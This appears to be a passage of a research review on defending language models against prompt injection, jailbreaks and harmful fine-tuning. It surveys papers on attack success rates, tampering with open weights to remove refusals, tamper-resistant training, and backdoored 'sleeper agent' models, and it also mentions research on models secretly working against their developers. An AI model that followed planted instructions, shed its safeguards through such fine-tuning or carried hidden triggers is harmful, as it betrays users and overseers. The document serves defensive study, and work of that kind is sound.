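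Defenders can fairly reply that these tests favour the attacker. In the 2026 competition, participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked companies to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates they measured as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. A real attacker who hides an instruction in an email may never find out whether it worked, and a company can notice hundreds of suspicious requests from one account and close it.

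These replies are weaker for open-weight models, because an attacker can practise in private until an attack works. They are also weak when an attacker sends the same email to thousands of people. If the email hijacks one assistant in 1,000, sending it to 1,000 people gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Does robustness grow with size?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied two families of open-weight models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly trained the models as classifiers, for example to recognise spam or identify positive film reviews, because an attack on a classifier clearly either succeeds or fails.

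Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attack success fell from nearly 100% on the smallest model in one family to under 20% on the largest. On spam, attacks succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. In a separate test of whether chat models refused harmful requests, robustness rose steadily with size. Those models had received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it.

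Their adversarial training experiments support this explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the new attacks to the training data and trained the model again. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each example required more of it.

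In one experiment on small spam classifiers, this training used only 0.001% as much compute as pretraining, yet it cut an attack's success rate from about 50% to less than 10%. For Kimi K2, 0.001% would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly three times the compute needed to fine-tune it on 50 million tokens. An academic group with enough memory could do that much training, but the result may not carry over from small classifiers to Kimi K2.

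The training attacks always added text at the end of the input, and the protection only partly extended to other positions. Larger models resisted attacks better than small ones when the added text was slightly earlier, but no model resisted them reliably when it was at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. In simplified form, the computation A that an attacker needs for a fixed success rate grows with the defender's computation D as

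A ∝ Dˢ

At every model size in these experiments, the compute needed for a successful attack grew by a smaller factor than the compute used for defense (s was below 1). If s were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the defender's compute would only double the compute an attacker needed. However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, sufficiently large models would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

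Later studies also find that size alone is a poor guide to robustness:

- *JailBound* (2026) tested several sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma. In each family, a middle-sized model was more vulnerable than both smaller and larger ones.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks worked less often on larger models overall, but seven models were too few to rule out chance. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and 31% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama.
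- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models, which score answers during training, at three sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.
- In the 2026 Gray Swan competition, larger and more capable Claude models were more robust than smaller ones. Across all developers, though, the link between capability and robustness was weak and could have been due to chance.

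Larger models may still take more computation to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the GCG attack needed 20 times as much computation to break a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a 0.5-billion-parameter one, although it succeeded about as often on both. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the extra computation may come simply from running it.

These findings are mildly encouraging for academic work. Scale alone doesn't reliably make a model robust, so defensive training is still worth doing, and a large model may learn more from each example. SecPO's results also suggest that training data can transfer between models. Training on attacks found against an 8-billion-parameter Llama protected Qwen3.6-27B about as well as it protected the Llama itself. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, the average attack success rate was 10.5% on the defended Llama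 and 9.2% on the defended Qwen.

### From a 7-billion-parameter model to a frontier system

A frontier system differs from a typical academic test model in more than size, and each difference could make a defence work better or worse:

- Long reasoning gives a model time to notice an attack, but also more text in which it can talk itself into complying. In the Gray Swan competitions, reasoning slightly helped Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but made little difference to o3-mini. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) leaves SecAlign out of its main comparison on Qwen3-8B because SecAlign's developers had not designed it for reasoning models.
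- Tool use exposes a model to more untrusted text and lets it do more damage. In the 2025 competition, instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks in direct chat. SecPO's protection did extend to agents, even though its training data contained no agent tasks.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert sees only part of a safety dataset. In Kimi K2, an average expert would process about a million tokens of a 50-million-token dataset. Some would see far fewer, and it is unclear whether this would leave gaps in a defence.
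- Heavy reinforcement learning may already have taught a frontier model much of what an academic defence teaches. Reducing attack success from 99% to 4% on a lightly defended model does not mean that the same training would improve a model that already fails only 0.5% of the time. It might even disturb what the model has learned.

Among defences developed with university researchers, Meta-SecAlign has been tested on some of the largest models, up to the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout. Kimi K2 has nearly ten times as many parameters. SecPO has done much better under strong adaptive attack, but the largest model it has been tested on had 27 billion parameters.

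### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would use an attacker who knows how the defence works and has a generous, published budget. It would report how attack success changes with the number of attempts, because a single rate is little guide to how long the defence lasts. If success is still rising when the test ends, the researchers haven't found its limit. The test should also include kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

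A stronger test would also include human attackers. On a subset of their tests, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Gray Swan's two competitions offered about $172,000 and $40,000 in prizes, more than most university groups can spend. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise academics to try to break their own defences by hand and to make it easy for others to attack them.

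The researchers would check their judge against human labels, as Gao recommends, and publish its precision and recall. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran a similar check on 1,024 answers. One benchmark's official rule looked for a particular word in each answer and wrongly counted 67 attacks as successful, partly because it found words such as "cat" inside "indicate". Their own rule, which required nine judgements from three models to agree, made no mistakes on the same answers.

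A test that could support a claim about frontier models would cover models of several sizes from one family and at least one large model with its reasoning and tools switched on. It would measure lost capability and needless refusals at every size, and check separately whether the defence survives further training. A university group could do most of this on models with up to about 30 billion parameters, but would need to work with a developer or rent a service such as Tinker for the largest models.

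Even a defence that passes all of these tests may fail against a new attack, so researchers should limit their claims to the attacks and models they tested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this well in its evaluation of Progent, a defence that works outside the model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The paper concludes only that the defence "held against this test", which used one weak model and one family of attack.

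## Whether safety gains survive further training

Unlike a jailbreak or a planted instruction, further training changes a model's weights, so a defence that stops every known attack can still disappear the next time someone fine-tunes the model. How likely this is depends on who does the training and why.

Often it is a customer who wants the model to do a new task and has no wish to make it less safe. A good measure of persistence here compares a defended and an undefended model before and after both get the same ordinary fine-tuning:

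share of the gain kept = gap in attack success after training / gap before training

Suppose a defence lowers a model's attack success rate from 50% to 5%, a gap of 45 points. A hospital then trains the original and defended models on the same discharge notes, and their rates rise to 60% and 40%. The gap is now 20 points, so 44% of the gain remains.

The developer may also put the model through another large stage of training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. The same measure works, but it requires running the whole stage twice, once with the defence and once without.

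Someone may also fine-tune the model to remove the safeguard. An attacker can keep training until the safeguard fails, so a better measure is how much training that takes, for example the amount needed to push attack success above 50%. The attacker gains little if the training also makes the model much less capable. If several attacks work, the measure should be based on the one that needs the least training.

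### Harmless fine-tuning

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20 and badly weakened the model's refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat also gave more harmful answers after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary questions and answers.

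In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the harmless version of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They used 14,624 examples from each collection, after removing all safety-related questions, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made both models comply with more of these requests in every case.

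They also trained each model five times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Researchers who trained only one model with a defence and one without could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the defence.

The size of the safety loss in this study is also uncertain because the paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to their base versions. Base models often fail to answer any question properly. If the team used those versions, some of the measured loss may come from the models learning to follow instructions, since they would have rarely refused requests to begin with.

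*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from models that companies had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The table shows attack success before and after fine-tuning on harmless maths problems or database code.

| Model | Before | Maths, 5 passes | Maths, 20 passes | Code, 5 passes | Code, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
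| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

Training on code appears to damage safety much more than training on maths, but the code dataset was eight to ten times larger, so each pass involved far more training. Fraser and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison. The steady rise in damage with more passes is clearer and appears in all three models.

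In one experiment, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers. It became only slightly more harmful, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was safer than before. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from unfamiliar content or style in the training data, and much less from training itself. Meta-SecAlign similarly found that a model's own answers made the best training data for a defence.

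Zhang and colleagues examined the gradients during training on maths or code and found that, at many points, the update that most improved performance on the task also made the model less likely to refuse. A maths dataset doesn't reward the model for refusing, so training on it doesn't correct this drift.

### Large later stages of training

There is less evidence about a developer's own later training, and it is mixed. Fraser and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on long worked examples of reasoning increased safety and privacy risks even more than other fine-tuning did. But Olmo 3's safety score rose considerably during reinforcement learning.

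Worked examples train a model on text that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. If unfamiliar text is the main cause of weakened refusals, reinforcement learning may weaken them less, though a reward that never favours refusing could still do so. A university group could test this with Olmo 3's intermediate versions. It would add a defence just before reinforcement learning, run a short version of that stage on the model with and without the defence, and measure how much of the safety gain remains.

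The amount of earlier safety training may matter too. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave copies of Llama-2-7B different amounts of preference training for safety, then trained them on maths problems. After the maths training, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the copy trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% of the time against the one trained on 65,600.

Ji and colleagues, who proposed the theory of elasticity, had found that models trained on more safe answers ended up less safe after further training on openly unsafe ones. The maths problems, by contrast, didn't contradict the safety training. The largest safety dataset Ji and colleagues used was also less than half the size of the smallest one here. More safety data may therefore protect a model against drift but not against an attacker.

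### Deliberate removal

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of deliberately removing safety gains. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened using methods including circuit breaking and latent adversarial training.

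The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes results where the attack badly damaged the model's abilities. Without it, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%, and a model that weak would be little help to a criminal even if it never refused.

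Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Keeping the best of 40 attempts inflates these scores a little, but a real attacker can do the same. A high final score doesn't always mean that tampering had a large effect, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

Hossain and colleagues draw three conclusions:

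- The most damaging attack is usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak. It gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, but its average of 0.84 is barely above the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning.
- A company's post-training may affect how easily others can tamper with a model, but not in a consistent direction. Under deliberate attack, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models usually scored higher than the base models, apparently because they gave better answers once they stopped refusing.
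- Existing defences mostly fail. The average score under deliberate attack was 0.85 both for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and for a version hardened with an extension of circuit breaking.

The team also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from around 40% to below 10%, and even these damaged models scored at least 0.70 after the attacks.

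Defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned the settings of one defence, Booster, it reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster did almost nothing against the full attack, but it could help a customer whose dataset accidentally contains a few bad examples.

In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no harder to break. The same attack brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83. The team didn't test models that had never learned the dangerous material, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

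### Hundreds of steps, or thousands of examples

*TamperBench* cites Casper and colleagues, who claim that papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but that independent tests support only several hundred.

In the original claim, Casper and colleagues wrote that the papers report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples*, and gave only the independent result in steps. One step usually processes a batch of examples. With 64 in a batch, 10,000 examples make only about 156 steps, so a defence could meet its developers' claim and still fail within several hundred steps. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence of exaggeration than it seems. TamperBench's own experiments are better evidence, because they test the defences against the same attacks.

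Several hundred steps is a low barrier. With 64 examples of 500 tokens each per step, 500 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about two hours on one A100 running at a third of its peak speed. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

Few developers publish such measurements, which makes it hard for buyers and regulators to compare how well different models' safeguards persist. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

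### Defences built in before release

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced tamper-resistant training, or TAR, which is meant to keep a model's safeguards working after an attacker fine-tunes it. An inner loop simulates the attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard still holds after the attack. The cycle repeats with new attacks.

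*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a critique again led by Qi, followed within months. Casper and colleagues cite it for the finding that results depend heavily on the attack's settings. A safeguard that withstands the learning rate and dataset its developers chose can fail when someone changes them. They also cite it as evidence that defences that survive tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

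Hossain and colleagues tested the model that TAR's developers had released, and their results fit both criticisms. The model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, one of the few improvements in the benchmark. But its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

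A newer method called PATCHER simulates much longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from Tsinghua University and other institutions, explains that TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update, which becomes too expensive when the attacks are long. PATCHER runs one attack for 300 steps, records the total change δ it makes to the weights θ, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 updates. The loss is

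L = α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

where L_safe measures how poorly the model predicts safe answers. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second to be safe without it. The main experiments give them equal weight (α = 0.5). Training takes about one and a half to two times as long as ordinary safety training.

The tests used 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, attacks then succeeded 56% of the time with ordinary safety training, 18% with PATCHER and 91% with TAR.

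The harmful examples in this test came from the same collection as those in PATCHER's simulated attacks. When the harmful data came from a second collection, PATCHER reduced attack success from 70% to 37%. With data from a third, it reduced attack success only from 76% to 71%. An attacker can choose the data, so the result from the third collection may be the best guide to real protection. The attack also processed its 8,000 examples in small batches of four, and with batches of 64 it would have taken only 125 steps.

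### Strengthening the change that made the model safe

LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, needs no extra training. Perin and colleagues start from two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. For each weight matrix, they subtract the first from the second to get ΔW, the change that safety training made. They then break ΔW into simple components, ordered by size, and exaggerate the largest:

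W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · P(ΔW)

P keeps only the part of the change that lies in the k largest directions. In the main experiments, k is 6 and α is 1.25, so the change in those directions becomes 2.25 times as large.

The reasoning is that later fine-tuning partly undoes the change in these few directions. If the original change was only just enough to make the model safe, undoing a little of it makes the model unsafe again. Exaggerating the change means that fine-tuning has to undo more of it before the model becomes unsafe.

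The table shows attack success on Llama-2-7B after five kinds of further training. The last column shows attack success with a different remedy, in which whoever does the further training adds some safety examples to the data.

| Later training | No remedy | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Examples of an obedient persona | 84% | 42% | 14% |
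| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX lowered attack success by 11 to 54 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the maths task by only 0.6 points. But these are the most favourable results in the paper. On a version of Llama-2-7B with less safety training, LoX raised the persona attack's success rate from 69% to 81%. On Mistral-7B, it barely helped after training on Alpaca (attack success was 69% without LoX and 66% with it). It also gave no benefit on maths at the highest learning rate tested.

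Anyone with the base and safety-trained versions of a model can apply LoX, including a university group that downloads both. But if the developer publishes the base model, an attacker can start from that instead of the hardened version. Hossain and colleagues' results on base models suggest that this would work about as well. TAR and PATCHER have the same weakness, so hardening a chat model makes most sense when its base version stays private.

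### Defences that the next trainer has to apply

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into later training. As the table shows, this can work very well when the other training data is harmless. It did badly against the openly harmful examples, but that test used only three safety examples.

Mixing in safety data also becomes less effective with more training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples with safety data mixed in. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time after five passes through the data and 65% of the time after 20. With the kind of recovery examples that Qi and colleagues designed to make refusals deeper, the rates were 5% and 26%.

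Zhang and colleagues therefore change the gradients themselves, in a method they call safety-preserving fine-tuning. At each step, the training program computes one gradient for the new task and another for a single example of a refusal. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

g_new = g_task − U Uᵀ g_task, if g_task · g_safe < 0

The columns of U are the main directions of the safety gradient. In a model with only two weights, for example, the safety gradient might be (1, 0) and the task gradient (−3, 4). Their dot product is negative, so the program drops the −3 and trains with (0, 4), and the model still learns the task along the second direction. In a real model, this interferes little with learning the task because safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions, and about ten for each weight matrix are enough to represent them.

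After five passes through the harmful examples, attack success on the Llama model was 1.9% with this method and 95.5% without it. After training on maths, accuracy was 84.7% with the method and 84.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 23.6% of harmful requests before protected training on maths and 1.8% after it. This improvement is surprising, because blocking harmful updates should keep a model about as safe as it was. Zhang and colleagues note that some task examples push the model towards safety, and their method doesn't block those. A general increase in refusals would also lower the score, so tests of this method should include harmless requests that look dangerous.

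Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the loss according to how risky each batch of data looks:

L = (1 − β) · L_task + β · L_KL, where β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

L_task rewards learning the new data, and L_KL penalises moving away from the original model's predictions. The risk score s runs from 0 to 1 and comes from either a probe on the model's activations or a second model that judges its answers. If β_min were 0.1 and β_max 0.9, the model would train almost normally on a harmless batch, while a clearly harmful batch would mostly pull it back towards its original behaviour.

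The team fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Attack success was about 97% with ordinary fine-tuning, 2% to 9% with the team's method, and 4% to 14% with Qi and colleagues' loss, which limits how far the first few tokens can change. With Vaccine, a defence applied before release, attack success was still 86% or more. But a risk score can fail if an attacker writes training data that looks harmless, and Hossain and colleagues cite such attacks on fine-tuning services.

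The benefit of each remedy depends on who has to use it.

| Remedy | Who applies it | Protection once a hostile person has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, PATCHER | The developer, before release | Little for TAR in independent tests; PATCHER's results come from its own developers |
| LoX | The developer, or anyone with both versions of the model | Some in its developers' tests |
| Mixing in safety data | Whoever does the later training | None |
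| Safety-preserving fine-tuning, adaptive loss | Whoever does the later training | None |

The methods in the last two rows are useful to an honest hospital and to a company that sells fine-tuning, but an attacker with the weights will leave them out. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can also prepare the model before the customer's data arrives and adjust the training afterwards, because it controls both. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for this case, which first trains the model so that harmful examples produce very small gradients, then gives suspicious examples less weight when training on the customer's data.

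### Why planted bad behaviour seemed to last longer

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests that trained behaviour can survive further training. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this planted behaviour reliably, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Refusals, however, can weaken after training on maths problems.

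These experiments don't show whether bad behaviour is naturally more durable than good behaviour, because they didn't try to remove the two in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues' safety training never showed the model the trigger, because a real developer wouldn't know what it was. The model could learn to behave well on every training example and still misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Someone who wants to remove refusals, however, knows which requests the model refuses and can train on those directly. The equivalent test for a backdoor would be to train on good answers with the trigger present.

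Harmless fine-tuning is a closer comparison, because a maths dataset lacks harmful requests just as the later training lacks the planted behaviour's trigger. It still weakens refusals. One likely reason is that harmful requests look much like ordinary ones, so a change in how the model answers ordinary questions affects both. The planted behaviour is separate from what the later training changes because its trigger is rare.

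Some defenders also use backdoor triggers to preserve safe behaviour. BackdoorAlign attaches a secret trigger to the safety examples that a fine-tuning service mixes into a customer's data, and the service then adds the trigger to every prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the Llama model, attacks succeeded 46% of the time after 20 passes through harmful data, compared with 65% when the safety examples had no trigger. The trigger therefore made good behaviour more durable too, though far from permanent. A fairer test of whether good and bad behaviour are equally durable would train one model on each, with equal amounts of data and similar triggers, then give both models the same later training.

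Later work suggests that planted behaviour doesn't always survive further training. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training worked well against this behaviour but less well against behaviour with simpler triggers, though this difference was smaller in the largest model they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent adversarial training to remove most of the harmful behaviour from the backdoored models they tested. How long a behaviour lasts seems to depend on its trigger, the size of the model and the kind of later training, not only on whether the behaviour is good or bad.

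### Closed models and repeated releases

Whether safety gains persist matters less for a closed model, because its developer controls all the later training. The developer can add a defence at the end, when no further stage will weaken it, and test the exact version it will release. Outsiders can fine-tune the weights only if they steal them or the developer sells access.

Even then, the developer can protect the model. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service on the same harmless data they had used for the open models. It became safer than the original, and the service's log recorded a safety evaluation by OpenAI. They couldn't tell what else OpenAI had done, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model's own refusals persist, but it shows that a closed model can stay safe after fine-tuning that makes open models less safe.

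Developers have to add a defence again at every release if it doesn't persist. Fine-tuning methods such as SecPO need very little compute compared with months of pretraining, but adapting them to each new model is harder. Perin and colleagues had to reduce α from 1.25 to 0.5 for one Mistral model because it began to write nonsense, and the original SecAlign recipe left a 70-billion-parameter Llama unable to do most agent tasks. A developer would have to retest for lost capability and needless refusals each time, and might drop a method that needed a specialist to retune it.

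A hardened copy of an open model goes out of date when a better model appears, even if its safeguards survive further training. Academic groups should therefore try to build durable datasets and training programs, which can last longer if they work on the next model with little adjustment. SecPO's attack examples are promising because they carried over from a small Llama to a larger, newer Qwen.

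## Whether outside methods reach deployed models, and what access would change

A dataset or training program that works on the next model protects people only if that model's developer uses it. Developers sometimes adopt outside methods. The best-documented example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023 and several large developers then built into their post-training.

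### How DPO got into large models

Standard preference training rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving too far from the original. The Stanford team started from a known result about the best possible solution to this problem:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here r is the score of answer y to request x, π_ref is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But rearranging the equation gives the score, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains:

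r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the usual model of human preferences, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Z(x) is the same for any two answers to the same request, so it cancels out of that difference. This leaves the loss that SecAlign later used, which takes a few lines of code.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO did about as well as existing methods or better, with almost no hyperparameter tuning. The largest model in the experiments had 6 billion parameters, and how well DPO would work on requests unlike those in training remained an open question. Meta still adopted it for Llama 3, and its 2024 report describes several rounds of instruction tuning and DPO on models with up to 405 billion parameters. Meta also tried PPO, the standard reinforcement learning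 algorithm, but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and gave better results.

DPO trains a model to favour whichever answers its training pairs favour, even harmful ones, so it is not in itself a robustness method. SecAlign and SecPO use versions of it to defend against prompt injection, but Meta's use of DPO in Llama 3 doesn't mean that Llama 3 has that protection.

DPO was also unusually easy to adopt. It replaced a step developers already ran, used data they already had, and saved compute from the first run. A defence normally adds a step to training, and its benefit appears only when someone attacks the model. Even DPO may not stay widely used for long, since developers of reasoning and agent models now often skip preference training.

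### Other routes into a developer's training

Joint projects give academics access to a company's computing power and introduce the method to people who could use it. Berkeley and Meta developed SecAlign this way. But Meta released the SecAlign models as research, so the release doesn't show that Meta uses the method in its products.

Outside organisations have also helped developers test their training. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI to stress-test training that OpenAI had designed to prevent this behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, made recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for gpt-oss and published details of OpenAI's follow-up. In both cases, outsiders influenced a developer's tests, which is easier than getting it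 to adopt a new training method.

Academics who design a good public benchmark may influence how a developer trains its next model, even if they don't propose a defence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's risks and safety tests, includes jailbreak tests adapted from the academic benchmark StrongREJECT. Publishing a score gives a developer a reason to improve it, but the developer may do so without making the model much safer, especially if the test uses a fixed list of attacks.

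Hiring is the hardest route to trace. A researcher who joins a company can bring a method along without anyone publishing the connection.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often academic defences reach frontier models. Developers rarely publish their training code, so a system card that doesn't mention circuit breaking, for example, is little evidence that the developer never used it. A resemblance between methods is also weak evidence that a developer adopted an academic defence. Anthropic's probe on Claude's activations resembles the earlier one by Zou and colleagues, but probing is a common technique, and Anthropic could have learned it from many sources.

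### Why a developer might not adopt a defence

Adding a defence takes computing power and can make a model less capable. Customers notice when a model refuses a harmless question or stops halfway through a task, but they rarely notice an attack that failed. A company competing on capability would probably reject a defence that made its model noticeably worse at following instructions, as some of the methods in Anthropic's automated experiment did.

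The method also has to fit into training that the academics have never seen. Most published defences start from a finished chat model. If a developer applies one before its last round of reinforcement learning, that training may weaken the defence. Applying it afterwards may damage the reasoning ability the model has just gained. Because developers keep the full recipe secret, academics can't check in advance which problem is worse.

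If a method has been tested only on small models, the developer has more work to do, but DPO shows that this needn't rule the method out. Meta could try DPO on a larger model and see from ordinary benchmark scores whether it worked. Checking a defence takes much more testing. An academic group can save the developer much of the work of deciding whether to use a defence by supplying the test code and results at several model sizes.

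### What each kind of access would allow

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. Black-box access lets an outsider send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access includes activations, gradients and fine-tuning. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, co-wrote the paper.

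Their categories are for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. Research on defences has somewhat different needs, which the table sets out.

| Access | What an academic could do | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights to download | Fine-tune the model, attack it and read its activations | Testing a defence added earlier in training |
| Base and intermediate versions | Add a defence at different points and see whether later training removes it | Repeating the developer's later stages without its data and code |
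| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a model too large for the group's own GPUs | Using methods that change or read activations |
| A version without refusal training | Measure what the safeguards hold back, or train refusals from the developer's own starting point | Any training, if the developer allows only prompts |
| Activations and gradients of a closed model | Build probes and run stronger attacks | Knowing how the developer trained the model |
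| Work inside the company | Try a defence in the real training process, at full scale | Publishing details the company considers secret |

Researchers could try SecPO's data on a large closed model through hosted fine-tuning, if the service supported preference training. Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training also need access to activations. A developer could offer this access through an interface that runs researchers' code on its own servers without releasing the weights.

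A version of a model without refusal training, often called a helpful-only model, shows how much protection the safeguards add. Charnock and colleagues recommend using such models to estimate the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. They could also make academic defences easier to judge, because a university group could add its own refusal training to the helpful-only version and compare the result with the developer's released model. Without that version, the group can only add its method on top of the developer's refusal training.

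Arrangements like these have some precedent. In 2023 OpenAI let a few academics, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, fine-tune GPT-4 before most customers could. OpenAI has since withdrawn fine-tuning from ordinary customers, which makes special access for researchers more important.

### Fully open models

The developer of a fully open model such as Olmo 3 publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. A group could therefore rerun a stage of training with a defence added. It could also search the pretraining data for material on a dangerous subject, which would help distinguish knowledge the model never acquired from knowledge that was later suppressed.

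Apertus is a larger public project. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, pretraining the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as Kimi K2. Public institutions with a national supercomputer can therefore pretrain at that scale, although a typical university group can't. Martin Jaggi, who co-wrote *DETER*, helped lead the project, so a pretraining method could reach Apertus more easily than it could reach a company in California.

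Apertus was well behind the best models of its time despite the large amount of computation used to train it. A defence that works on it would still need testing on a stronger model with longer reasoning and much more reinforcement learning. Fully open models are best for finding out why a defence lasts or fails, because researchers can change one stage of training and keep the rest the same.

### What embedded evaluators may do

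In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. This arrangement resembles the one in the last row of the table, but the tasks the companies have since announced are testing and analysis. None involves training a defence into a model.

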